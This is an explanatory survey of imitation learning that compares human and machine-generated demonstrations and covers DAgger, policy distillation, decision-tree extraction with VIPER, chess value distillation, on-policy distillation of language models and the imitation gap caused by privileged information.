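Reinforcement learning optimises the reward the programmer wrote down, but a person doing the same task may have a different goal. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory that people facing a hard task look for an acceptable result instead of the best one. For example, a beginner steering a simulated lunar lander may be content with a slow, jerky landing as long as the craft doesn't crash.

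In one experiment, students learned from two sets of lander demonstrations. One set came from a deliberately mediocre PPO policy with an average return of 112, and the other came from non-expert players with a game controller, who averaged 173. Although the players did better, most of the standard methods did far worse with their data. A behavioural clone scored 164 when trained on the policy's demonstrations and −75 when trained on the players', and GAIL scored 256 and −254. A new method, which tries to do at least as well as the demonstrations on several measures at once, reached 193 with the players' data.

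The people scored higher on average, so the demonstrations' scores can't explain the gap. Differences in goals are one possible cause, but people's recordings also contain irregular noise and mixed strategies. The tasks may also have differed, since Shah and colleagues specify continuous controls only for the test with people.

Optimising a reward can produce demonstrations that are hard to imitate. In Xu, Li and colleagues' *RLDG* (2024), reinforcement learning trained robots to place objects in a bowl as fast as possible, which probably meant letting go as soon as the object cleared the rim. A student trained on their demonstrations timed the release less precisely and sometimes let go too early, so the object bounced out.

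### Strategies only a machine finds

In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) recorded demonstrations for a group of three wheeled robots, some from a human operator and some from policies trained with PPO. One mission rewarded average forward speed. The operator could tell the robots to drive straight until they met an obstacle and then turn on the spot, which slowed them down at every wall. The policy trained with PPO learned to drive the robots in tight circles, so they hardly ever had to slow down.

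The operator had no command for driving in a curve, so they couldn't have used this strategy even if it was obvious. The policy may seem more ingenious than the operator partly because the control device limited what the operator could do.

The students reproduced some of the differences between the two sets of demonstrations. Students of PPO turned almost on the spot. Students of the operator covered the whole arena, as the operator's robots had. Unlike the operator, they steered in curves to avoid stopping, and they scored higher than the operator on the coded reward.

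### When the demonstrator changes which algorithm wins

Orsini and colleagues at Google Research tested on a large scale whether such differences matter for choosing an algorithm. They studied adversarial imitation learning, the family of methods that includes GAIL, by building one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and training over 500,000 agents with it. They first trained more than 120,000 agents with random combinations of 57 settings. They then dropped the clearly poor options and trained over 250,000 more, varying 43 settings.

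A "task" in this study is an environment paired with a kind of demonstrator. Five environments had simulated bodies that learned to run or walk. In three more, a simulated five-fingered hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Trained policies demonstrated all eight, and people also demonstrated the door and the hammer, for a total of ten tasks. Each task had 11 demonstration trajectories, and the program used only every twentieth state–action pair from them.

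An agent's score was its average return over all of training, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the expert 1. To judge an option, such as one reward function, Orsini and colleagues took the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. This is roughly the expected best score from 13 random combinations of the other settings. An option therefore couldn't rank lower merely because it needed different settings from the alternatives.

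| Choice | Best with trained policies' demonstrations | Best with people's demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the student | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| Discriminator size | One hidden layer, with the number of units of little importance | One hidden layer with fewer units |
| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation, though simpler tasks needed none | PUGAIL |
| Discriminator inputs | States and actions, on most tasks | States alone |

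In the table, D is the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. So the reward that worked best with people's data is the original GAIL reward. The other reward comes from a later method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

Regularisers, which keep the discriminator from memorising the demonstrations, helped more with people's demonstrations than with a trained policy's. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's quirks than to a trained policy's. One regulariser, spectral normalisation, limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change when its input changes. Another, PUGAIL, changes the training loss so that the student's behaviour no longer counts as entirely unlike the expert's.

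The rewards differ mainly in how they treat states that the expert never visits. With a perfect discriminator, training on the GAIL reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between student and expert, while training on the AIRL reward minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a student spends 1% of its time in states the expert never visits and otherwise matches the expert, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0035, out of a maximum of 0.69, but the KL divergence is infinite.

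With human demonstrations, the student may not have been able to avoid such states. People could end an episode as soon as they considered the task done, but the student always had to run for exactly 200 steps. A student that opened the door after 120 steps would have no demonstration of what to do for the remaining 80. Some human recordings were longer than 200 steps, and to match those the student would have had to move faster than the person did. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the better result without actions has the same cause, because a student moving at a different speed needs different actions.

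According to the team's explanation, two of the four rows in the table may partly reflect how the recordings were made rather than how people act. A fairer comparison would let the student stop when it finished, or make the people continue to the end.

The human data had other faults. Some of the hammer demonstrations had low returns and were probably failures. The door's reward was highest when the door was fully open, and a person might stop a little short of that. The pen's human data was a single very long recording and wasn't usable, so only two environments had data from both sources. According to the abstract, "artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human data", but the body of the paper includes the caveat that two environments are too few for general conclusions. The study shows that the best settings can change with the source of the data, but not how often they do.

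### The same reversal in robomimic

Mandlekar and colleagues found a similar reversal between methods that don't use discriminators. Besides cloning, they tested **offline reinforcement learning**, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without practising. One such algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), estimates the values of actions but considers only those that resemble recorded ones. The table gives success rates when the student knows the exact positions of the objects.

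| Task and source of data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can, trained agent | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| Can, one experienced person | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Can, six people | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Square nut, one experienced person | 79% | 84% | 50% |
| Square nut, six people | 53% | 78% | 14% |

BCQ beat cloning on the machine-generated data in the table's first row and lost to it on every human dataset. The machine-generated data came from 13 snapshots of one agent, saved at regular intervals during training, with 300 episodes from each. Most of the snapshots never succeeded, and the last few succeeded 70–80% of the time. A clone copies the failures along with the successes, but BCQ can use the recorded rewards to tell them apart, so its better result on this data doesn't mean that trained policies are hard to clone.

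The lack of failures in people's recordings does not fully explain why BCQ did badly on them. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. On this dataset, cloning reached 64% and BCQ only 45%.

Robomimic provides little evidence about students that copy a single fully trained policy, because none of its machine-generated data came from one. Its findings on the choice of algorithm agree with those of Orsini and colleagues, though it used different methods and tasks.

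### When people are the better demonstrators

In five of Kraus and Kuckling's six robot missions, the human operator's scores varied less than those of the PPO policies. Some PPO policies failed at their mission, and even a single policy's score varied more from run to run than the operator's did.

However, the study's design favoured consistent human data. The operator could repeat a demonstration until it looked satisfactory, and gave high-level commands, such as "come here", which a program carried out. The recordings are therefore partly artificial and contain none of the tremor or overshoot that comes from steering a robot by hand.

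The exception was foraging, in which the robots carried virtual items between two coloured zones. The operator's scores varied more than PPO's but were much higher, usually above 150, while no PPO run reached 100.

Even so, Kraus and Kuckling could not train a good student from the better demonstrations. Both sets of students drove around quickly and more or less at random. The operator could see the whole arena and place waypoints, whereas each robot could sense only nearby robots, collisions, its own speed and the colour of the floor beneath it. When an expert sees more than its student, the student may be unable to follow even excellent demonstrations.

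In another mission, the robots had to gather in one place. The operator brought them together quickly and then left them standing for most of the 51-second recording. Students trained on these demonstrations mostly stood still and approached each other slowly. In PPO's demonstrations, the robots usually kept moving after they had gathered, and students trained on those did better.

### Robots trained on machine-made demonstrations

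Recent comparisons on robot arms mostly favour artificial experts over human demonstrators. The comparisons involve **vision-language-action models**, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train these models on demonstrations by people who control the robot remotely, which are slow and expensive to collect.

Xu and colleagues trained a small specialist policy for each task by reinforcement learning and used its successful episodes to train two general models. They also trained the same models on the same number of successful episodes by skilled people. One of the models needed 45 specialist episodes or 300 human episodes to plug in a monitor connector every time. With a USB-C connector that was absent from the training data, the model reached 100% success after 150 specialist episodes but levelled off at 90% with human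 data, even after 900 episodes.

To find out why, Xu and colleagues kept the states from people's recordings of another insertion task but replaced every action with the one the specialist would have chosen there. This closed most of the gap between the two kinds of data, so most of the benefit came from the specialist's actions and a smaller part from the states it visited. Near the hole, the specialist usually moved decisively in the right direction, while people made small movements that were only slightly biased towards it.

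Yang and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat artificial experts as one group. They compared demonstrations from people, ordinary PPO and a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. Each source provided 50 demonstrations for each of 130 simulated tasks. Students of people succeeded 76.6% of the time, students of ordinary PPO 69.3%, and students of the diffusion policy 81.9%. The gap between the two artificial experts' students was larger than the gap between people's students and either of those groups. On the long tasks, though, people's data was slightly better than the diffusion policy's, at 66% against 63%.

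All students did poorly on tasks absent from training, succeeding 1.5% of the time with human data, 2.1% with the diffusion policy's data and 5.2% with a mixture. Yang and colleagues attribute the mixture's higher rate to its combination of varied human behaviour and the trained policy's consistency. Some of the gain could also come from having more data, if the mixture held more demonstrations in total.

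Zhu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on a real robot. When reinforcement learning replaced human demonstrations, success rose from 60% to 80% for a cube and from 70% to 100% for a cola bottle. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the differences are two and three successes.

These studies compare people with artificial experts that perform their tasks successfully. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where reinforcement learning can produce an effective controller. People also helped train these experts. Xu and colleagues' specialists learned with occasional human interventions, and Yang and colleagues' diffusion policy began as a clone of a few human demonstrations. In a recent variation, *DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) uses generated human motions to guide reinforcement learning for a humanoid robot. The resulting episodes train a vision-language-action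 model without new remote-control recordings for each task.

### What a benchmark with only artificial experts can show

Many imitation learning benchmarks use only trained policies as experts, as Ho and Ermon did when they introduced GAIL. This is the right way to test whether an algorithm can copy a trained agent, because it uses the same kind of expert. Orsini and colleagues' warning also applies in reverse, so results from human demonstrations are not a reliable guide to how easily an outsider could copy a deployed agent.

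An artificial expert also allows controlled experiments that would be difficult with people. An experimenter can pool two policies, insert pauses of a known length or give the expert a memory, and measure the effect of that one change. Xu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by replacing actions.

A benchmark built from artificial experts' demonstrations cannot establish which algorithm is best for learning from people, because the ranking of algorithms changed with the demonstrator in both Orsini and colleagues' study and robomimic. It also cannot cover tasks for which no good artificial expert exists. Mandlekar and colleagues had human data for five simulated tasks but machine data for only the two easiest, because their reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't solve the others even after substantial tuning.

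A high return can be misleading even for agents trained to imitate. In several of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, an episode ends when the simulated body falls over. The GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, so a student earns more by staying upright longer, whether or not it moves like the expert. This reward scored much better than the alternatives on such tasks, but correcting for episode length removed the advantage. A benchmark that reports only returns can count staying upright as successful imitation, so it should also measure how often the student acts as the expert does.

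Some artificial experts are more consistent than others. A benchmark with one finished policy per task tests students on about the most consistent expert possible, whereas recordings of a real product may mix behavior from before and after an update.

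## What can a student learn by querying the expert?

Most of the students described so far learned from recordings, so the demonstrator decided which states they saw. With query access, the student's trainer can choose the states instead, and an artificial expert can often provide more than an action for each one. A method can use either of these advantages or both.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, finds useful states by letting the student act. In cart-pole it would work like this:

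1. The expert balances the pole for a few episodes, and the student trains on the recording by behavioural cloning.
2. The student controls the cart, and a recorder stores the states it reaches, such as a steep lean that the expert always avoids.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the push it would have made.
4. The trainer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and retrains the student on the whole pool.
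5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the trainer keeps the student that does best in a validation test.

DAgger largely fixed cloning's faults in both of Ross and colleagues' games. The kart driver almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the planner labelled the states in which early students got stuck, and later students learned to get free. On average, they covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units in each level.

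For a person, step 3 is tedious and unnatural. The kart goes where the student steers it, whatever the person does with the joystick. A trained network does the same calculation to label a state as to act in it, and its labels don't get worse however many states it labels.

### Why the loss grows linearly

A student trained by behavioral cloning that makes mistakes at rate ε in the states the expert visits can lose up to T²ε over T steps. DAgger is designed to achieve the smaller bound uTε, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards.

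To see where this bound comes from, suppose the student controls the first t steps of an episode and the expert controls the rest. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the student does. Raising t by one hands over a single decision, in a state that the student itself has reached. If student and expert agree there, nothing changes. If they disagree, the loss rises by at most u. Let εₜ now be the probability of disagreement at step t of the student's own episodes, and ε the average. Adding up all T handovers gives a loss of at most

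u(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = uTε

This is true of any student, but it is useful only if ε is small in the student's own states, and those states change whenever the student does. DAgger handles this by pooling the data from every round. Each round tests the current student on the states it has just reached, and the next student is the policy that best fits all the data so far. If the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), then by a standard result in online learning, the students' average error over N rounds exceeds the error of the best single policy for the whole pool by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/N. At least one of the N students does as well as the average, so after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, that student loses at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the best single policy's error on the pool.

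The guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. If one wrong push can drop the pole permanently, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again. ε_N is small only if some student in the class can match the expert across the whole pool.

Cloning also doesn't always need DAgger, given Foster and colleagues' result on log loss. Querying helps more when the student is too simple to copy the expert everywhere, as with the linear classifiers that learned from the Mario planner.

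### Policy distillation

In DAgger, the student gets an action from the expert for each state, while in policy distillation it gets the expert's full output. Suppose the expert's values for three actions are 10.0, 9.9 and 2.0. An action label records only that the first action is best, while the full output also shows that the second is nearly as good and the third is much worse.

Rusu and colleagues turned such values into probabilities with a **softmax**:

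p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The **temperature** τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best action. For the three values above:

| Temperature | First action | Second action | Third action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The student then learns to reproduce these probabilities. Training minimises the KL divergence, summed over the recorded states:

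Σₐ p(a | s) ln[p(a | s) / π(a | s)]

It is zero when the student's probabilities π equal the expert's.

Distillation of image classifiers usually raises the temperature, because a classifier otherwise gives its second choices almost no probability. Rusu and colleagues instead lowered it, trying temperatures from 1 down to 0.001, and 0.01 worked best. A temperature of 0.01 would erase the near-tie in the example, but Atari action values are often much closer together. Two values 0.01 apart give the same 0.73 and 0.27 at that temperature, so the right temperature depends on the scale of the values.

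They compared this loss with two alternatives, using students of the same size as the experts. The scores are percentages of the expert's:

| Game | Best action only | Squared error on values | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 77.6 | 33.9 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 101.4 | 99.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.9 | 94.4 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 147.6 | 122.2 | 155.0 |

Copying the expert's action values did worst, although it uses the most information. The student is trained to minimize squared error, which doesn't measure whether it picks the right action. If the expert's values for three actions are 10.0, 9.9 and 2.0, a student that outputs 9.9, 10.0 and 2.0 has an error of only 0.02 but picks the wrong action, while one that outputs 10.0, 9.9 and 5.0 has an error of 9 but picks the right one.

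The advantage of full probabilities over labels alone is modest except on Breakout. It may also be slightly inflated, because the team chose the temperature using these same four games.

They used this loss to train the compressed students described earlier, whose scores on individual games varied widely around the average. The smallest student, with 62,000 parameters, achieved 137% of its expert's score on Seaquest but only 21% on Space Invaders. These networks are tiny by today's standards, but engineers still use the technique. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), for example, repeats their advice to keep the temperature low and uses the same loss to train compact controllers for mobile-phone networks.

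Rusu and colleagues asked for richer labels but did not adopt DAgger's idea of collecting states by running the student's policy. Their experts generated all the states, taking random actions 5% of the time for variety. According to *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022), later studies got better results when the student's policy chose most of the actions during distillation.

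### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

Action values also show where mistakes are expensive. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used them to train decision trees. A decision tree is a series of threshold tests, such as whether the pole leans more than one degree to the right, that ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs DAgger with a tree as the student. Before training each tree, it resamples the pool so that each state appears in proportion to

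V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the expert's own choice. For the values 10.0, 9.9 and 2.0, the weight is 8.0. For 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8 it is 0.2, so the tree sees that state a fortieth as often. The weight depends on the worst possible mistake, not the likeliest one. In the state with weight 8.0, confusing the first two actions costs only 0.1 but counts as much as choosing the third.

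The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play the Atari game Pong perfectly from a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, while DAgger with labels alone needed 7,967. Training a tree directly from rewards worked less well. On cart-pole, one such method scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes.

Small trees matter because software can prove facts about how they behave. In a version of cart-pole where the cart also had to move right, a tree with one test and two possible pushes earned the maximum score of 200. A solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that this tree would keep the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics.

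Verification can also find faults that test scores miss. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree scored perfectly over 50 games. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one test to the tree, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they could not check whether it had others.

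On ordinary cart-pole, the researchers wanted to prove the stronger property that the system settles back to the centre after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree had this property, because the reward counts only the steps for which the pole stays up. They therefore switched to a classical expert, a controller that computes its pushes from the physics. The solver verified that the new tree was stable for small disturbances.

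VIPER depends on a tree being able to approximate the expert, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs poorly when the tree can't. For a simulated running robot, the tree nearly matched the network's score (4,014 against 4,189), but it needed 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to check by eye. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, are not the best possible for their size.

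### Moves or values in chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared labels on a much larger scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Their expert was Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through future moves, and their students were neural networks that chose a move without searching. The team had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million online games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion values and took the equivalent of about 24 years on one processor, so querying a planner can take a lot of computation.

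They trained small students on three kinds of label from one million games. One student predicted Stockfish's best move. Another predicted the value of a position and chose the move that left the opponent worst off. The last predicted the value of each move and chose the highest. Elo is the standard chess rating, and the table gives it relative to the student that learned moves:

| What the student predicts | Puzzles solved | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of labels |
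| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games yield about 30 times as many move values as best moves. With equal numbers of labels, the two kinds of value were equally useful, and students trained on either still scored about 250 points higher than students trained on best moves alone.

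Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap would largely close if the student learned the expert's whole distribution over moves, but they did not test this. Rusu and colleagues' Atari results support this idea, though with smaller gains. Part of the 250 points may also come from extra computation, because the students that predict values run their network once for every legal move before choosing, while the student that predicts moves runs its network only once.

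The choice of states also had a large effect. The team removed duplicate positions, which made common openings rarer in training than in real play. A student trained on this data solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while one trained on positions at their natural frequencies solved only 49.9%.

The largest student reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2,299, below its expert, Stockfish, at 2,711.

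Values can also omit information the student needs. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced win as 100%, whether it took three moves or five. In a winning position, the student could therefore switch between plans without finishing the game, much like the student on the ring that learned from two experts. They fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the student's top moves when all of them were almost certain to win.

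### From game moves to words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) explains how this fits the imitation learning framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each token. The transition rule just adds the chosen token to the text.

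Errors also compound when a student is trained only on an expert's texts, because it has never had to continue from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues had already tried DAgger on a small problem of this kind, reading handwritten words letter by letter with the previous guess as an input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

**On-policy distillation** applies the idea to language models. The student writes a response, the expert computes its own next-token probabilities at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the expert's. Unlike DAgger, the usual version discards old responses and has the updated student write new ones.

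*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) established the method in roughly its present form. ImitKD, a method from 2020, had trained students on a mixture of their own texts and a fixed dataset. The 2023 paper also tested students trained only on their own texts. The expert had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did in summarising news, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school arithmetic. In summarisation, on-policy training with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries beat ordinary distillation with all the articles.

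### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so a trainer has to choose a direction. **Forward KL** weights each token by the expert's probability, as in Rusu and colleagues' loss. **Reverse KL** weights it by the student's:

Σₐ π(a | s) ln[π(a | s) / p(a | s)]

Suppose the expert assigns a probability of 0.495 to each of two good continuations and 0.01 to a nonsensical one. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three, and another puts 0.98 on one good continuation and 0.01 on each of the others.

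| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the even student, because the focused student almost never produces a continuation that the expert uses half the time. Reverse KL favours the focused student, because the even one writes nonsense a third of the time. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. The difference matters most when the student is too small to match the expert exactly.

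Neither direction is always better. Agarwal and colleagues got their best results with reverse KL when training students to follow varied instructions. In translation, compromises between the two directions worked better than either. Reverse KL made the students' summaries less diverse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the direction is a separate choice from the source of the text, so a trainer can use either direction with the student's writing or the expert's.

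Reverse KL has the practical advantage that it can be estimated from one number per token from the expert. The full calculation needs the expert's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but ln π(a | s) − ln p(a | s), computed only for the token the student wrote, equals the reverse KL on average. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* takes an intermediate approach, using the 16 tokens that the student rates most probable.

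Scoring only the tokens the student writes saves work but gives the student less information. If the expert strongly prefers a token that the student never writes, the student can learn from these scores that its own choices are poor, but not what to write instead. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. The student can observe the expert's preferences directly in texts the expert has written.

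### Costs and results

On-policy distillation is now a standard step in training language models. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models that used it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised experts, which resembles Rusu and colleagues' merger of ten Atari agents on a much larger scale. Developers mostly distil models they control, but anyone who can collect enough of a model's answers can distil it without the owner's consent.

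The main attraction of querying the expert is that it takes less compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* quotes the Qwen team's figures for a small model on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. After training on an expert's texts, the model scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole solution, whereas in on-policy distillation the expert scores every token. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the expert.

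Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment. Its student had reached 60% by training on 400,000 expert solutions, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The lab estimated that ordinary distillation would have needed about two million solutions to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computation if the expert's solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if the expert had to generate them. Both ratios are rough because the lab extrapolated the progress of ordinary distillation.

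A student can also learn the expert's habits. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student learned to reason more briefly, as its expert did, without a task reward or any loss of performance.

### When on-policy distillation fails

A higher-scoring expert can make a student worse. Li and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning. When they distilled its earlier version into it, it lost everything it had gained, as expected when a model is trained to match a weaker one. But when they instead used a 7-billion-parameter expert from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student still fell to about its earlier level.

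An expert's score measures the text it writes itself, while on-policy distillation uses only the probabilities it assigns to the student's text. Li and colleagues infer that the large and small experts were almost interchangeable on the student's text. Experts that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced much bigger gains. Compatibility with the student also mattered. Of two experts with broadly similar scores, the better teacher was the one whose likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start, and the other never caught up.

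The expert may also be unable to help when the student begins badly. DAgger works well with a planner partly because a planner can compute a sensible move from almost any position, but a language model may have no good way to continue a muddled argument. In the earlier bound, u is large when the expert cannot recover from the student's mistakes. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) calls this problem prefix failure and finds that the expert's probabilities split between two kinds of continuation. If the student gets caught in a loop of repeated phrases, the expert may predict more repetition, which removes the training signal.

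Thinking Machines Lab gives a milder example, in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The expert penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. This helps if the penalties fall on the tokens that determine the answer, but a good score late in a response is no evidence that the response is right.

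In a small simulation, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that reverse KL gave unstable training signals when the expert was uncertain and spread its probability over many tokens.

As one remedy, Li and colleagues trained the student on the expert's own texts before switching to the student's. This rescued runs that had been failing, and DAgger begins the same way. Long responses remain difficult. Li and colleagues found that the expert's signal became less reliable later in a response, and that instability began in the late tokens and spread back to earlier ones. It is therefore unclear whether the method can train agents on very long tasks.

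## When is a skilled artificial expert a poor teacher?

A high score is weak evidence that an expert is a good teacher, because it measures how well the expert does with its own inputs and network, in the states it usually reaches. A student may get less information, have a smaller network and end up in states the expert avoids.

### Information the student lacks

Suppose an agent faces two doors. One gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, and a coin toss before each episode determines which is which. The agent can open a door at once or first look behind them at a penalty of 0.1. The expert has **privileged information**, meaning information that it can observe and the student cannot. It already knows which door gives +1, so it opens that one immediately and receives the full reward.

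The student sees two identical doors. The expert opens the left door in half of the demonstrations and the right door in the other half, so log loss is lowest when the student gives each door a probability of 0.5. A student that does this earns ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on average. The best student would look first and earn 0.9. The expert earns 1, so 0.1 of the imitator's shortfall is unavoidable because the student has to look for information, and the other 0.9 is due to imitation.

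More demonstrations cannot close this gap. They only make the estimate of the same even split more precise, and the student's average loss on this decision never falls below ln 2, or about 0.69.

Querying the expert doesn't solve the problem either. If DAgger asks the expert what the student should do in front of the doors, the expert answers "left" in half of the episodes and "right" in the other half, but never "look". An untrained student may look by chance, and the expert's next label then teaches it to open the door it has seen to be good. But the expert's label for the previous step is to open a door immediately, so DAgger gradually trains the student not to look.

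The expert's action values are misleading in a subtler way. Looking is worth 0.9 to the expert, because the expert would open the right door afterwards. Each door is worth 0 when averaged over both cases, so a student that learned these averages would look. But a useless pause with a penalty of 0.05 would be worth 0.95 by the same reasoning, so the student would pause forever. The values are calculated as if whoever acts next knows the right door, so they don't measure the benefit of finding out.

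The example is a relative of the Tiger Door, a classic problem that Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, cite as a basic failure of learning from privileged experts. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the **imitation gap**. They prove that a student with unlimited capacity and perfect training ends up with

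π_student(a | o) = E[π_expert(a | s) | s looks like o]

In words, its probability for an action is the expert's probability averaged over all the states that look the same to the student.

To the student, one expert with hidden information therefore looks like several experts with conflicting habits, as on the ring. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a goal at one end. Suppose the student starts in the middle, ten steps from either end, and sees only one step ahead. If its training data contain both goal positions equally often, it walks at random until it sees an end. On average, this takes 9² = 81 steps, and reaching the goal takes another ten. A student that walked straight to one end, and turned back if the goal wasn't there, would need 19 steps on average.

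In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call an expert "impossibly good" when no policy with the student's inputs can match its return. They derive conditions that an expert must meet for a student to find its own best policy from advice alone. For experts that don't meet these conditions, they propose a method that also uses rewards.

### Tests with hidden goals and enlarged images

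Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured the gap on several simulated tasks. In Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a goal in one of the corners. Only the expert sees which corner. In TunnelVision, an agent crosses a field of obstacles. The expert sees every neighbouring square, while the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the others. CollectHealth is a three-dimensional navigation task. The table gives success rates:

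| Task | Expert | Cloning | DAgger | Reinforcement learning without an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corners | 100% | 24% | 38% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 100% | 12% | 15% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 100% | 28% | 84% | 78% |

Cloning got 24% in Corners, about what a student would get by going to one corner and staying there. Visiting all four corners takes only 28 steps, and students trained on rewards alone always found the goal. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the expert's observations, the imitation methods matched or nearly matched the expert, so the missing information explains most of the failures. In CollectHealth, querying helped a great deal, which suggests that much of cloning's loss came from compounding errors.

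The same problem occurs in models that answer questions about images. Some developers train these models with an expert that receives an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, while the student receives only the whole image. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, examined four published students trained this way from the same original model. That model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7% to 59% of questions, because the expert already had the crop and never demonstrated zooming. The students also agreed with false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model.

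Even so, the students averaged 77% to 81% on six benchmarks, compared with 71% for the original model, so an expert can improve a student's answers while making the student worse at searching.

### Changing the expert

RAIL, Mammadov and colleagues' method, trains the expert to act only on information that the student could also obtain. Two networks translate the expert's and the student's observations into a shared code. Training makes the two codes for the same moment similar and the codes for different moments distinct. The expert then learns from rewards using this code. Rewards do not adjust the two networks, because the code would otherwise pick up information that only the expert has and that raises its return.

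In Corners, a separate network predicted the goal from the expert's code with 25.4% accuracy, about chance. The expert therefore had to search for the goal, and the student could copy the search. Students succeeded in 100% of episodes in Corners and TunnelVision and 98% in CollectHealth. The method needs paired observations from the same moments, which a simulator can supply but an outsider's recordings of a finished product cannot.

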